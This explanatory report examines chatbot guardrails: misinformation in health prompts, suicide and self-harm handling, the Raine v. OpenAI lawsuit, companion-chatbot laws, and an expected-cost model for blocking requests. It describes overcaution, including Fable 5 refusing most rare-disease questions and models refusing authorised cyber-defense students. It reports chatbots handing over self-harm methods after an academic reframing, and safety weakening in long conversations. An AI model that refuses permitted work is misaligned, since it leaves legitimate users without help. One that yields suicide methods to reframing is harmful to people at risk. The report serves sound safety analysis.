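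The tools gave no reason in 206 of the 364 cases where they produced no image. In those cases, a teacher would have to guess whether the subject or the wording was the problem.

### False claims inside an honest question

In the disinformation tests, users know they are asking for false information. Chen and colleagues' drug-name experiment was closer to an honest mistake. Some people come even closer to one when they give the chatbot a false claim as background, assuming it is true.

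Omar, Sorin and colleagues studied this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed summary of their work, they ran more than 3.4 million prompts on 20 models. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models.)

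The false claims came from three kinds of text. Doctors took real hospital discharge notes, which tell patients what to do after they go home, and inserted one false recommendation into each. They also selected 140 health myths from online forums and checked invented clinical scenarios. The researchers then asked each model to identify any false medical information in the text.

With neutral wording, the models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* gives a failure rate of about 9% for casual social media language and 46% for clinical language. For example, several models accepted a discharge note that recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed gullet.

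Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior researchers, says in the Mount Sinai release that for these models the truth of a claim matters less than "how it is written". Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, builds a similar idea into a theory and calls it "clinical language shielding". Nobody has yet tested this framework, and the paper offers no new evidence.

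The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the style of writing. Live Science reports that the researchers repackaged the same claim in clinical language, but the fuller summary describes separate collections with different claims. Myths from online forums may be easier to catch because many websites have debunked them, and the models could have learned from those pages. An invented recommendation in a hospital note wouldn't have been debunked online. A fairer test would present each false claim in both styles.

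The researchers varied the wording around each claim. An appeal to popularity, which argues that many people believe something, reduced acceptance to about one in eight. An appeal to authority increased acceptance overall. It did so for the discharge notes and invented scenarios, but acceptance of the forum myths barely changed. Live Science reports instead that endorsement by a senior clinician made the models more sceptical. The fuller summary is more reliable here because it breaks the result down by type of text, and it agrees with what MedGemma did when a supposed doctor recommended staying at home.

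Larger models generally did better. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. There were exceptions, and one model seemed almost immune only because it didn't answer in the required format.

The prompts asked the models to look for errors, so errors may be harder to catch in ordinary use. A patient who pastes in a discharge note and asks for a summary gives the model no hint that the note might contain one.

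Chatbots can give problematic health advice even when the user hasn't supplied a false claim. *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a *BMJ Open* audit of chatbots' answers to questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Reviewers rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic. The auditors chose fields where misinformation is common, so the rate for all health questions is probably lower.

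A model that accepts false advice about milk may lack the knowledge to reject it, so neither study is mainly a test of guardrails. But both show a gap in guardrails that screen for bad intentions. A patient's discharge note gives a request filter no reason to block it, and the patient isn't asking for anything the model was trained to refuse. Catching an error in the note requires checking the medical claim itself, which Girish Nadkarni, another of the senior researchers, says should happen before a system presents the claim as fact. ChatGPT and Claude wrote no disinformation for people who asked for it in November 2025, but that result doesn't show whether either would detect a false line in a hospital letter.

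## Requests about suicide and self-harm

When a request is about suicide or self-harm, the person in danger is usually the user. Refusing may keep a method from them, but they still need help, whereas refusing to write a false article about vaccines protects other people and does the user little harm. The chatbot therefore has to apply a hard guardrail and a soft one in the same reply, leaving out anything the person could use to hurt themselves and trying to connect them with someone who can help. A test that checks for only one of these will pass some chatbots that fail to do the other.

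The meaning of a request also depends on what came before it. A question about a medicine's side effects is routine, unless the same person wrote an hour earlier that they no longer wanted to live. A filter that reads one message at a time can't distinguish the two cases. Signs of danger may also be spread over several days.

These conversations are a tiny share of a chatbot's traffic but involve many people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million people would have such conversations each week. OpenAI warns that these conversations are hard to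 detect and that its estimates may change.

### Questions at different levels of risk

Ryan McBain, the RAND researcher who considers deliberate trickery unlikely in most conversations, led the best-known test of plain questions, published in 2025. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide for risk, from very low to very high. The team then put each question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, collecting 9,000 answers. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, calls this study the most methodologically robust of the four it compares on how well chatbots judge risk.

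ChatGPT and Claude directly answered the questions that clinicians rated very low risk every time, and all three chatbots declined the ones rated very high risk. Between those extremes, their answers were inconsistent and didn't follow the clinicians' ratings well. The chatbots also declined some harmless requests for help.

Questions at the extremes of risk are the easiest to handle because their wording usually makes the risk clear. For those in the middle, a direct answer may put someone in danger, while a refusal may turn away someone looking for support. Despite the 100 repeats, the study covers only 30 questions, each asked without any surrounding conversation. It also measures only whether a chatbot answered directly, which doesn't show whether it offered help when it declined.

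In another study in the same review, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini together rated the risk to veterans lower than mental health professionals did in the most acute cases, and higher in the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, so its recommendation did not distinguish those in most danger from the rest.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. In an August 2026 review focused on young people, Zuromski and colleagues report that chatbots have become much better at responding to explicit statements, and that the latest models get nearly perfect scores on existing benchmarks. Chatbots still do worse when the risk is implicit. In one study, they responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to prompts that combined a personal setback with a request for information that could be used for self-harm.

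A chatbot can also recognise the risk but respond badly. One study in the review covered 29 chatbots, most of which offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. In another, only 4% of answers to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. This may mean developers have made some chatbots too cautious to be useful.

When researchers asked chatbots to rate possible replies to a suicidal person, the chatbots consistently overrated replies that sounded warm, even those that suicide experts judged inappropriate. This bias is also a problem for testing, because a language model that grades other models' answers could give high scores to poor advice that sounds kind.

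### When a stated risk stops counting

Annika Marie Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University tested how chatbots respond after refusing a request. They first told each chatbot plainly that the user was at risk and asked for information about self-harm or suicide. Then, in the same conversation, they recast the request as hypothetical or academic.

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity all refused requests about suicide and self-harm at first and then gave detailed information, according to Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions*. A fifth system, Pi AI, kept refusing. Within two turns, most of the models had given enough information to answer the original request.

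This is worse than the reframing failures in medical tests such as Buskila's, because the conversation here already contained a clear statement of danger, and an academic purpose stated afterwards was no good reason to disregard it. In the medical tests, the model had no other information about the person, who could plausibly have been studying for an exam.

The experiment shows that several leading products could fail this way in 2025, but not how often they did. The researchers were trying to get as far past the guardrails as they could. It would also help to know how the models respond to the academic request when nobody has mentioned a risk. If they give the same answer, the earlier mention of risk made no difference.

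Schoene and Canca acknowledge that people can find the same information elsewhere, but Canca argues that a delay still helps because self-harm can be impulsive. On this view, a guardrail that a determined user can eventually get past may save someone whose impulse fades first. However, this only works if getting past the guardrail takes a while, and two turns take perhaps a minute.

The researchers told the companies behind the four chatbots what they had found and received only automated acknowledgements.

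### OpenAI's safeguards and long conversations

OpenAI described its own safeguards on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) sets out several layers:

| Layer | What it does | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy | Hard for the instructions, soft for the rest |
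| Classifiers | Block answers that go against the training, more strictly for minors and people who aren't logged in | Hard |
| Referrals | Direct people to 988 in the US, Samaritans in the UK and an online directory elsewhere | Soft |
| Break reminders | Suggest a pause during very long sessions | Soft |

OpenAI also had people review conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of these conversations.

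The company admitted to weaknesses in two of these layers. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious an answer was and let it through. Parts of the model's safety training could also "degrade" in long conversations, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that broke its rules.

OpenAI did not explain why this happens. One possibility is that safety training includes too few very long conversations. Another is that hundreds of earlier messages outweigh what the model learned in training about a single dangerous request. Kirgis and colleagues independently found that ChatGPT-4o's referrals also declined in the long conversations they simulated.

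Starting a new chat frees the model from the effects of a long exchange, but the model may also lose the warning signs in it. A person who spoke of suicide yesterday can ask an ordinary-looking question today, and without the earlier chat the model can't connect the two.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the August version. It estimated that undesirable responses in real use had fallen by 65%. Its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

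OpenAI produced these figures itself, using its own definition of a good response. Clinicians who rated some of the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so part of the score depends on whose judgement the company adopts. Their ratings did show an improvement, with 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. The system keeps them for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to consider earlier messages in the same conversation.

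The company reports that safe responses "improved by 50%" in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations, but it doesn't give the rates before and after. If the first figure means that the rate rose by half, the earlier rate was at most 67%, since the new one can't exceed 100%. If it means 50 percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, the system failed at least a third of the long-conversation tests before the update.

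That is hard to compare with the reliability of over 95% that OpenAI had reported seven months earlier, because the company selected the two sets of deliberately difficult conversations differently and may have tested different models. A claim that a model is reliable in long conversations means little without a description of the conversations tested.

The summaries can also contain mistakes. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake about someone's state of mind could make ChatGPT needlessly cautious in a later chat, although OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

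In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) quotes the group's test results from Oregon's complaint. Across more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot failed to mention any source of help, even a general medical one, 25% of the time.

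If the prompts were independent, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, so a few unlucky replies wouldn't explain the result. But the testers chose the prompts, and Oregon is citing the result to win a lawsuit. The result also concerns only the soft guardrail, so a reply without a helpline may still have withheld everything dangerous.

### Whether people follow a referral

Even a reliable referral may not lead to help. In interviews cited by Zuromski and colleagues, none of the adults who had used chatbots during a crisis reported using a crisis line after a chatbot suggested one, and some found the suggestion distressing. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people use these services after a chatbot mentions them. The companies have data on who clicks the referrals, but outside researchers can't see it.

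Zuromski and colleagues propose testing a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the person directly to a human counsellor instead of giving them a phone number. This would remove a step at a moment when even a call may feel impossible. Someone would have to decide what happens when no counsellor is free, and who is responsible during the transfer.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announces an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Parents can already receive safety notifications about a teenager through the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025. These measures don't rely on the person in crisis to act, but someone has to set them up beforehand. For some teenagers, notifying a parent could put them in more danger.

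### Misuse or defect in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. The central dispute is whether a person in crisis who gets harmful content from a chatbot has misused it or exposed a defect in it.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents set out two tests for defective design under California law. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, and the second if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. They argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, fails both, and that a teenager confiding in it was a foreseeable use.

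Much of their case is that OpenAI replaced a hard guardrail with a softer one. They allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to keep the conversation going and give users space to feel heard. In February 2025, they say, the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They point out that ChatGPT still refused some requests involving copyright.

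OpenAI, by contrast, says publicly that it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively. The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a chatbot can discuss suicidal feelings while withholding methods. The parents acknowledge that the new instructions barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm, but argue that it could not reliably follow that rule while also staying in the conversation whatever happened.

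Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing ended the conversations or alerted them. If so, the classifier detected the danger, but the company had not connected it to any effective response. The parents reject the explanation that safeguards weakened over long conversations, saying ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange.

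OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its November 2025 answer that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, citing NBC News, quotes the company as attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

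Gizmodo lists the rules that OpenAI says Adam broke. They required minors to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and barred all users from using it for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's response "disturbing" and objected to the company blaming Adam for breaking its terms.

The claim that Adam's use was unforeseeable looks weak, since OpenAI forbids users from bypassing its safeguards and trains ChatGPT to respond to people in crisis. The company's admission about long conversations is of limited use to his parents, because it came four months after his death and doesn't show what the company knew while he was using the product.

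OpenAI has a better argument on causation. A court could find the use foreseeable and still decide that other causes mattered more, or that the safeguards were reasonable for their time. The 100 referrals support both the company's claim that ChatGPT tried to get him help and the parents' claim that referrals were no substitute for withholding the content. Referrals and flagged messages are separate counts, so the figures of 100 and 377 could both be right.

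The courts may never reach the question of misuse if ChatGPT isn't legally a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that this point will be decisive if a court accepts it. In an earlier case against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The Raines also plead negligence, which can apply to services as well as products.

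In February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate the Raine case with 11 others and paused them until a trial judge took over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits by eight state attorneys general in October, and Oregon sued in November. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

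### What the companion-chatbot laws require

Two American states have passed laws imposing duties of this kind for companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional connection. Zuromski and colleagues report that these products generally handle teenagers' crises worse than general-purpose chatbots do and refer teenagers to help less often, perhaps because their developers design them to keep people engaged.

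New York's law took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 in January 2026. The duties in the laws as enacted divide into hard and soft ones as follows.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent suicide and self-harm content (hard) | The operator must have a protocol for preventing it | No separate duty |
| Prevent sexual content for known minors (hard) | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct | No such duty |
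| Refer users to crisis services (soft) | When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | When the system detects such thoughts or self-harm |
| Say that the chatbot isn't human (soft) | To known minors, and to anyone whom it could reasonably mislead | At the start, though no more than once a day, and every three hours |
| Suggest a break (soft) | To known minors, every three hours by default | No such duty |

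New York's law consists almost entirely of soft duties. An operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, and its protocol must include a referral, but the law doesn't expressly require the chatbot to withhold anything.

California's main hard duty has a soft element. The operator must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, but the statute gives a crisis referral as one way of doing this. An operator could therefore follow its protocol and still deliver a dangerous answer with a helpline number underneath. A court would then have to decide whether the protocol counted as one for preventing such content.

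A strict reading of "suicide content" could include an explanation of warning signs or a conversation about how to support a friend. An operator that blocked the whole subject to be safe would repeat the mistake of the chatbots that declined harmless requests for help.

The timed notices are easy to enforce, but their timing doesn't depend on what the user is saying. Someone can reach a crisis in ten minutes, and a reminder that the chatbot isn't human doesn't restore safeguards that have weakened during a long exchange.

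Neither law clearly covers every general chatbot. California's definition includes systems *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, while New York's covers systems *designed* to simulate a relationship. ChatGPT fits California's definition more easily than New York's, although a company could contest both.

The laws also differ in who can enforce them. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. These counts will show how often the soft guardrail was triggered, but not how many people called the helpline.

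## Choosing between blocking and discouraging

When an operator blocks a kind of request, it prevents some harm but also turns away people who asked for a good reason. One way to weigh these is to compare their expected costs. Let p be the chance that such a request leads to harm if the chatbot answers it, H the size of the harm, e the share of the harm that blocking averts, and B the cost of denying a legitimate user. Blocking is worthwhile when

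p × H × e > (1 − p) × B.

The left side is the average harm that blocking prevents per request, and the right side is the average cost to people who would have come to no harm. Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p > B / (B + H × e).

A guardrail acts only on the text, so p is an average over everyone who sends a similar request. The share e is below 100% because some people will rephrase the request or find the answer elsewhere.

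### Two invented cases

Suppose one user asks whether a common painkiller is safe with a cold remedy, and another asks for technical details that could help someone make a biological weapon. The table measures every harm relative to the harm of refusing to answer the painkiller question, which counts as one unit.

| | Medication question | Request with catastrophic potential |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
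| H, size of the harm | 2,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| e, share averted by blocking | 20% | 5% |
| B, cost of denying a legitimate user | 1 | 5 |
| Expected harm averted, p × H × e | 0.04 | 50 |
| Expected cost of denial, (1 − p) × B | about 1 | about 5 |
| Better choice | Answer | Block |

The medication result is fairly robust. The chance of harm would have to be 25 times higher, about 1 in 400, before blocking became the better choice. The other result is fragile, even though the margin looks large. If p were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in a million, blocking would prevent only 0.5 units of harm, against a loss of 5.

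All these inputs are guesses, but some would be easier to replace with data. Hospital records could help estimate the harm from a bad drug combination, but there are no such records for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Trials such as Hong and colleagues' study of laboratory novices give some idea of how much a chatbot adds, which puts a limit on e. The chance of harm is the hardest to measure because operators rarely learn what users did with an answer. Researchers can count wrongful refusals, but the count is only part of B, since one refusal may waste ten seconds of a person's time and another may lead someone to delay treatment.

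The formula also compares blocking with doing nothing, when the operator could add a warning instead. If the warning averts a share s of the harm and costs each legitimate user b, blocking is better than warning when

p × H × (e − s) > (1 − p) × (B − b).

Experiments on disclaimers suggest that s is often small. It is probably close to zero for someone who wants a weapon, because that person has no reason to heed the warning. A soft guardrail is more useful when the reader is the one at risk, such as a patient, who has a reason to heed it.

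### Wrongful blocks and delay

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* tests the hypothesis that no guardrail can minimise missed harm, lost usefulness and inconvenience at once. It ran commercial filters, open classifiers and general language models on sets of harmless and harmful text. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to a perfect 1 and combine precision (the share of texts given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of texts deserving a label that get it).

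| Filter | Harmless text that sounds harmful | Harmless public prompts | Harmful requests | Proven attacks | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.07 s |
| Bedrock | 0.938 | 0.112 | 0.922 | 0.994 | 0.2 s |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.904 | 0.986 | 0.05 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 0.857 | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.988 | about 8 s |

F1 understates wrongful blocking. If every text in a set is harmless, precision is perfect, and a filter that passes a share r of the texts scores 2r / (1 + r). Bedrock's score of 0.112 therefore means it passed only about 6% of one set of harmless prompts. Many prompts in that set ask the model to play a role, which may have looked like an attack. On the harmless text that sounds harmful, a score of 0.920 means about 15% was wrongly blocked, and 0.857 means about 25%.

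Azure let through almost everything, harmless or not. The Claude-based filter caught nearly all the harmful text but took eight seconds per check, which delays every user, including those whose requests it allows.

Enkrypt AI's filter is fast and does well in all four columns, which seems to contradict the paper's title. Enkrypt AI employees wrote the paper, so an independent test would be more convincing. The study doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable, because it compares different products instead of varying the threshold of each one. The language models it used date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them.

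### Anthropic's broad biology filter

Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company accepted tighter restrictions because misuse in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic". In the terms above, it judged H so large that it would tolerate a high total burden on legitimate users.

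Users soon complained about refusals of harmless questions. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes screenshots in which the system flagged school-level biology, and some people threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured the problem in July. They sent eight sets of questions to Fable 5 through the API, and it refused a substantial share of six:

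| Question set | Refused | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, medical licensing exam | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA, specialist exams | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA with images | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |
| PathVQA, tissue images | 71 of 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench, rare disease diagnosis | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% |

Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of any text set. Fable 5 had the knowledge, since it got 96.6% of the licensing questions right when it answered. Of the 258 it refused or got wrong, 215 were answered correctly by all three other models.

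On the licensing exam, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the part on basic science, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. A filter designed to block weapons research could plausibly also block questions about how cells and drugs work. But that doesn't explain the refusals on rare diseases, and Okonkwo and colleagues couldn't determine which safeguard was responsible.

Rewording the rare disease requests to remove the professional setting recovered only 104 of the 1,115 refusals. The recovered cases were very uneven. The rewording recovered 2 of 624 in a collection dominated by severe childhood metabolic disorders, but 42 of 82 in another, where the answered cases were mostly adult autoimmune diseases. (The paper presents the rates for each collection as results under the original wording, but the counts match the reworded test.)

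Anthropic's design was supposed to reduce the harm of a false positive by passing flagged questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. With that fallback, B is only the difference between a better answer and a slightly worse one. Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of the fallback in their API test. All 1,945 refusals listed Fable 5 as the responding model, although that field doesn't prove what happened inside the system. The fallback may have worked only in Anthropic's own products, in which case other companies' users got no answer.

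On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mainly affects everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, which now goes to Opus 5, and Anthropic expects some false positives to remain. The company spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, and says it checked that the new version still identified harmful content. If it did, much of the original blocking had greatly inconvenienced users while preventing little harm.

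### How often chatbots refuse health questions

Fable 5 was unusual at launch. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages and counted the replies that declined outright and gave no useful information. Gemini 3 Flash never refused, while o4-mini refused 0.03% of questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and GPT-4o refused 0.44%. Nearly all of GPT-4o's refusals were in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2%), so even a low average can hide worse service for speakers of some languages.

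*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused 10 (1.6%), Fable 5 refused 3 (0.5%), and the rest refused none. Most of Opus 5's refusals involved psychiatric medication or clinicians asking about patient care. A clinician may be better able than a patient to find the answer elsewhere, but the delay could affect someone already in treatment.

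Both studies counted only complete refusals, so neither shows how often a model gave a vague answer when it could safely have given a useful one. Such failures get less attention than dangerous answers. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) points out that audits of medical models look for unsafe answers rather than harmless questions that go unanswered.

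### Legitimate users who sound like attackers

Cybersecurity resembles medicine in that defenders and attackers discuss the same techniques, much as toxicologists and poisoners discuss the same substances. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. The organisers had authorised the work, so every refusal denied help to a legitimate user.

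The models, all from 2024, refused 291 requests (12.2%), counting vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

Requests containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But the published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained such words, so roughly 250 of the 291 refusals happened without them. A statistical model using the words and any claims of authorisation predicted refusals only slightly better than chance (0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One using a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The language models therefore seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones in content, whatever their purpose.

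Models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of requests that didn't. The difficulty of the tasks could explain part of this difference, so Campbell and colleagues removed the statements from the same requests, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models may have learned to associate these claims with attempts to get around safeguards.

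In Buskila's test, MedGemma did the opposite and gave more prohibited content when a prompt claimed a doctor's authority. Neither response is much use to an honest professional. Anyone can type a false claim, so a model that believes such claims will help some liars, and one that distrusts them will penalise people for explaining themselves. Vetting programmes avoid this problem for the people they admit.

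Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's more recent cybersecurity filters produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. A more permissive rule reduces false positives even if the filter gets no better at telling users apart.

### Flat refusals and partial answers

The downside of denying a user's request also depends on how the system does it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to play users with harmless or malicious motives and rate the replies to their neutrally worded requests, which gave 3,840 ratings. Each reply was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to a safer subject, a partial answer or a full answer.

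People liked full answers best. Partial answers came next, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as satisfaction and perceived helpfulness. The motive assigned to users mattered very little compared with whether the reply matched what they expected.

Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with bad intentions, so a response's popularity is not evidence that it is safe. They were also rating prepared replies to other people's questions, and someone who needs to know tonight whether to give a child another dose may find a general answer as useless as a refusal.

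The partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' study were deliberately vague, with no notice that anything was missing. This approach is poorly suited to medical advice, because a patient could mistake an incomplete answer for a complete one. A health chatbot should say what it has left out and where to find it, although this might make its partial answers less popular than the ones in the study. OpenAI's safe completions can include such a statement.

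The nine models studied rarely gave partial answers without being told to, and several reward models ranked them low. All these models predate OpenAI's safe completions.

### When the refusal itself does harm

So far, B has covered only people whose requests would have led to no harm. But a refusal can also hurt the person it is meant to protect. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm".

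Ni and Yang argue that someone who confides in a chatbot may come to feel safe with it. If a message about self-harm then triggers a scripted refusal, the change in tone can feel like rejection when the person most needs support. The person may feel ashamed, become more distressed and be less willing to seek help from anyone else. They compare this to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which counts as abandonment under professional ethics.

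The argument is plausible, but it rests on a conceptual paper and users' own reports, chiefly one anonymous social media post. This evidence doesn't establish how often a refusal makes someone's condition worse. Ni and Yang acknowledge that a chatbot lacks a therapist's shared goals and professional accountability, so the comparison may overstate the bond that a refusal breaks.

If the harm is real, it changes the calculation. Let A be the average harm that an abrupt refusal does to a person at risk. The left side of the original formula becomes

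p × (H × e − A),

and blocking could do more harm than good even before counting anyone else. If blocking would avert little of the harm because the information is easy to find, a modest A would be enough.

However, a system can withhold a method without ending the conversation. Ni and Yang themselves propose a staged refusal in which the chatbot explains its limits early, acknowledges the person's distress, says in plain language what it can't discuss and offers a choice of next steps, such as contacting a friend or planning a call to a helpline. The chatbot also makes clear that the limit comes from its design and isn't the person's fault. This would keep the hard guardrail on the method but replace the harmful stock message.

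Nobody has tested the proposal. A long, gentle exchange could keep someone talking to a chatbot when they need immediate help from a person, and the chatbot's assurances of partnership could deepen their dependence on it. A trial would need to compare whether people reach help as well as how they feel about the reply.

### What a second layer adds

An operator can combine guardrails instead of choosing one. Suppose a model fails to refuse 2% of prohibited requests and a filter misses 10%. If the errors are independent, both fail on 2% × 10% = 0.2% of requests. If the filter misses every request that the model would answer, both fail on 2%, and the filter adds no protection. Out of a million prohibited requests, 2,000 would get through in the first case and 20,000 in the second.

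Even a weak link between the errors matters. If the two failure rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between the failures is ρ, the share that gets past both is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With these rates, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the combined failure rate from 0.2% to about 0.6%.

Reframing tends to create such a link because both guardrails read the same words. A request that looks like schoolwork to the filter probably looks like schoolwork to the model too, especially if both learned from similar examples. In this invented case, one request in ten uses a reframing, and the two layers fail independently within each group:

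| | Plain requests (90%) | Reframed requests (10%) | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails to refuse | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| The filter misses | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Both fail | 0.05% | 6.05% | 0.65% |

The combined failure rate is more than three times the 0.2% calculated from the averages, and reframed requests account for 93% of the failures. An operator that tested only plain requests would expect a failure rate of 0.05%.

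Evidence on this is limited. In the MEDHARM test by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation service seemed to catch mainly the requests that two of the models would have refused anyway, which suggests linked errors. The results for Llama Guard are less informative because only about one request in 1,100 got past both it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the errors were independent, we would expect about 0.25 such failures, so a single one can't show whether they were linked.

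Guardrails are less likely to fail together if they use different information, such as the request, the model's answer and the account's history. Adding another classifier that reads the same message may help much less, even if it performs well on its own.

When hard guardrails fail, the remaining harm depends on what the reader does next, so a soft guardrail can still reduce it. It mainly helps people who asked in good faith, such as a student whose question really was for school or a patient to whom the model confidently gave a wrong answer.

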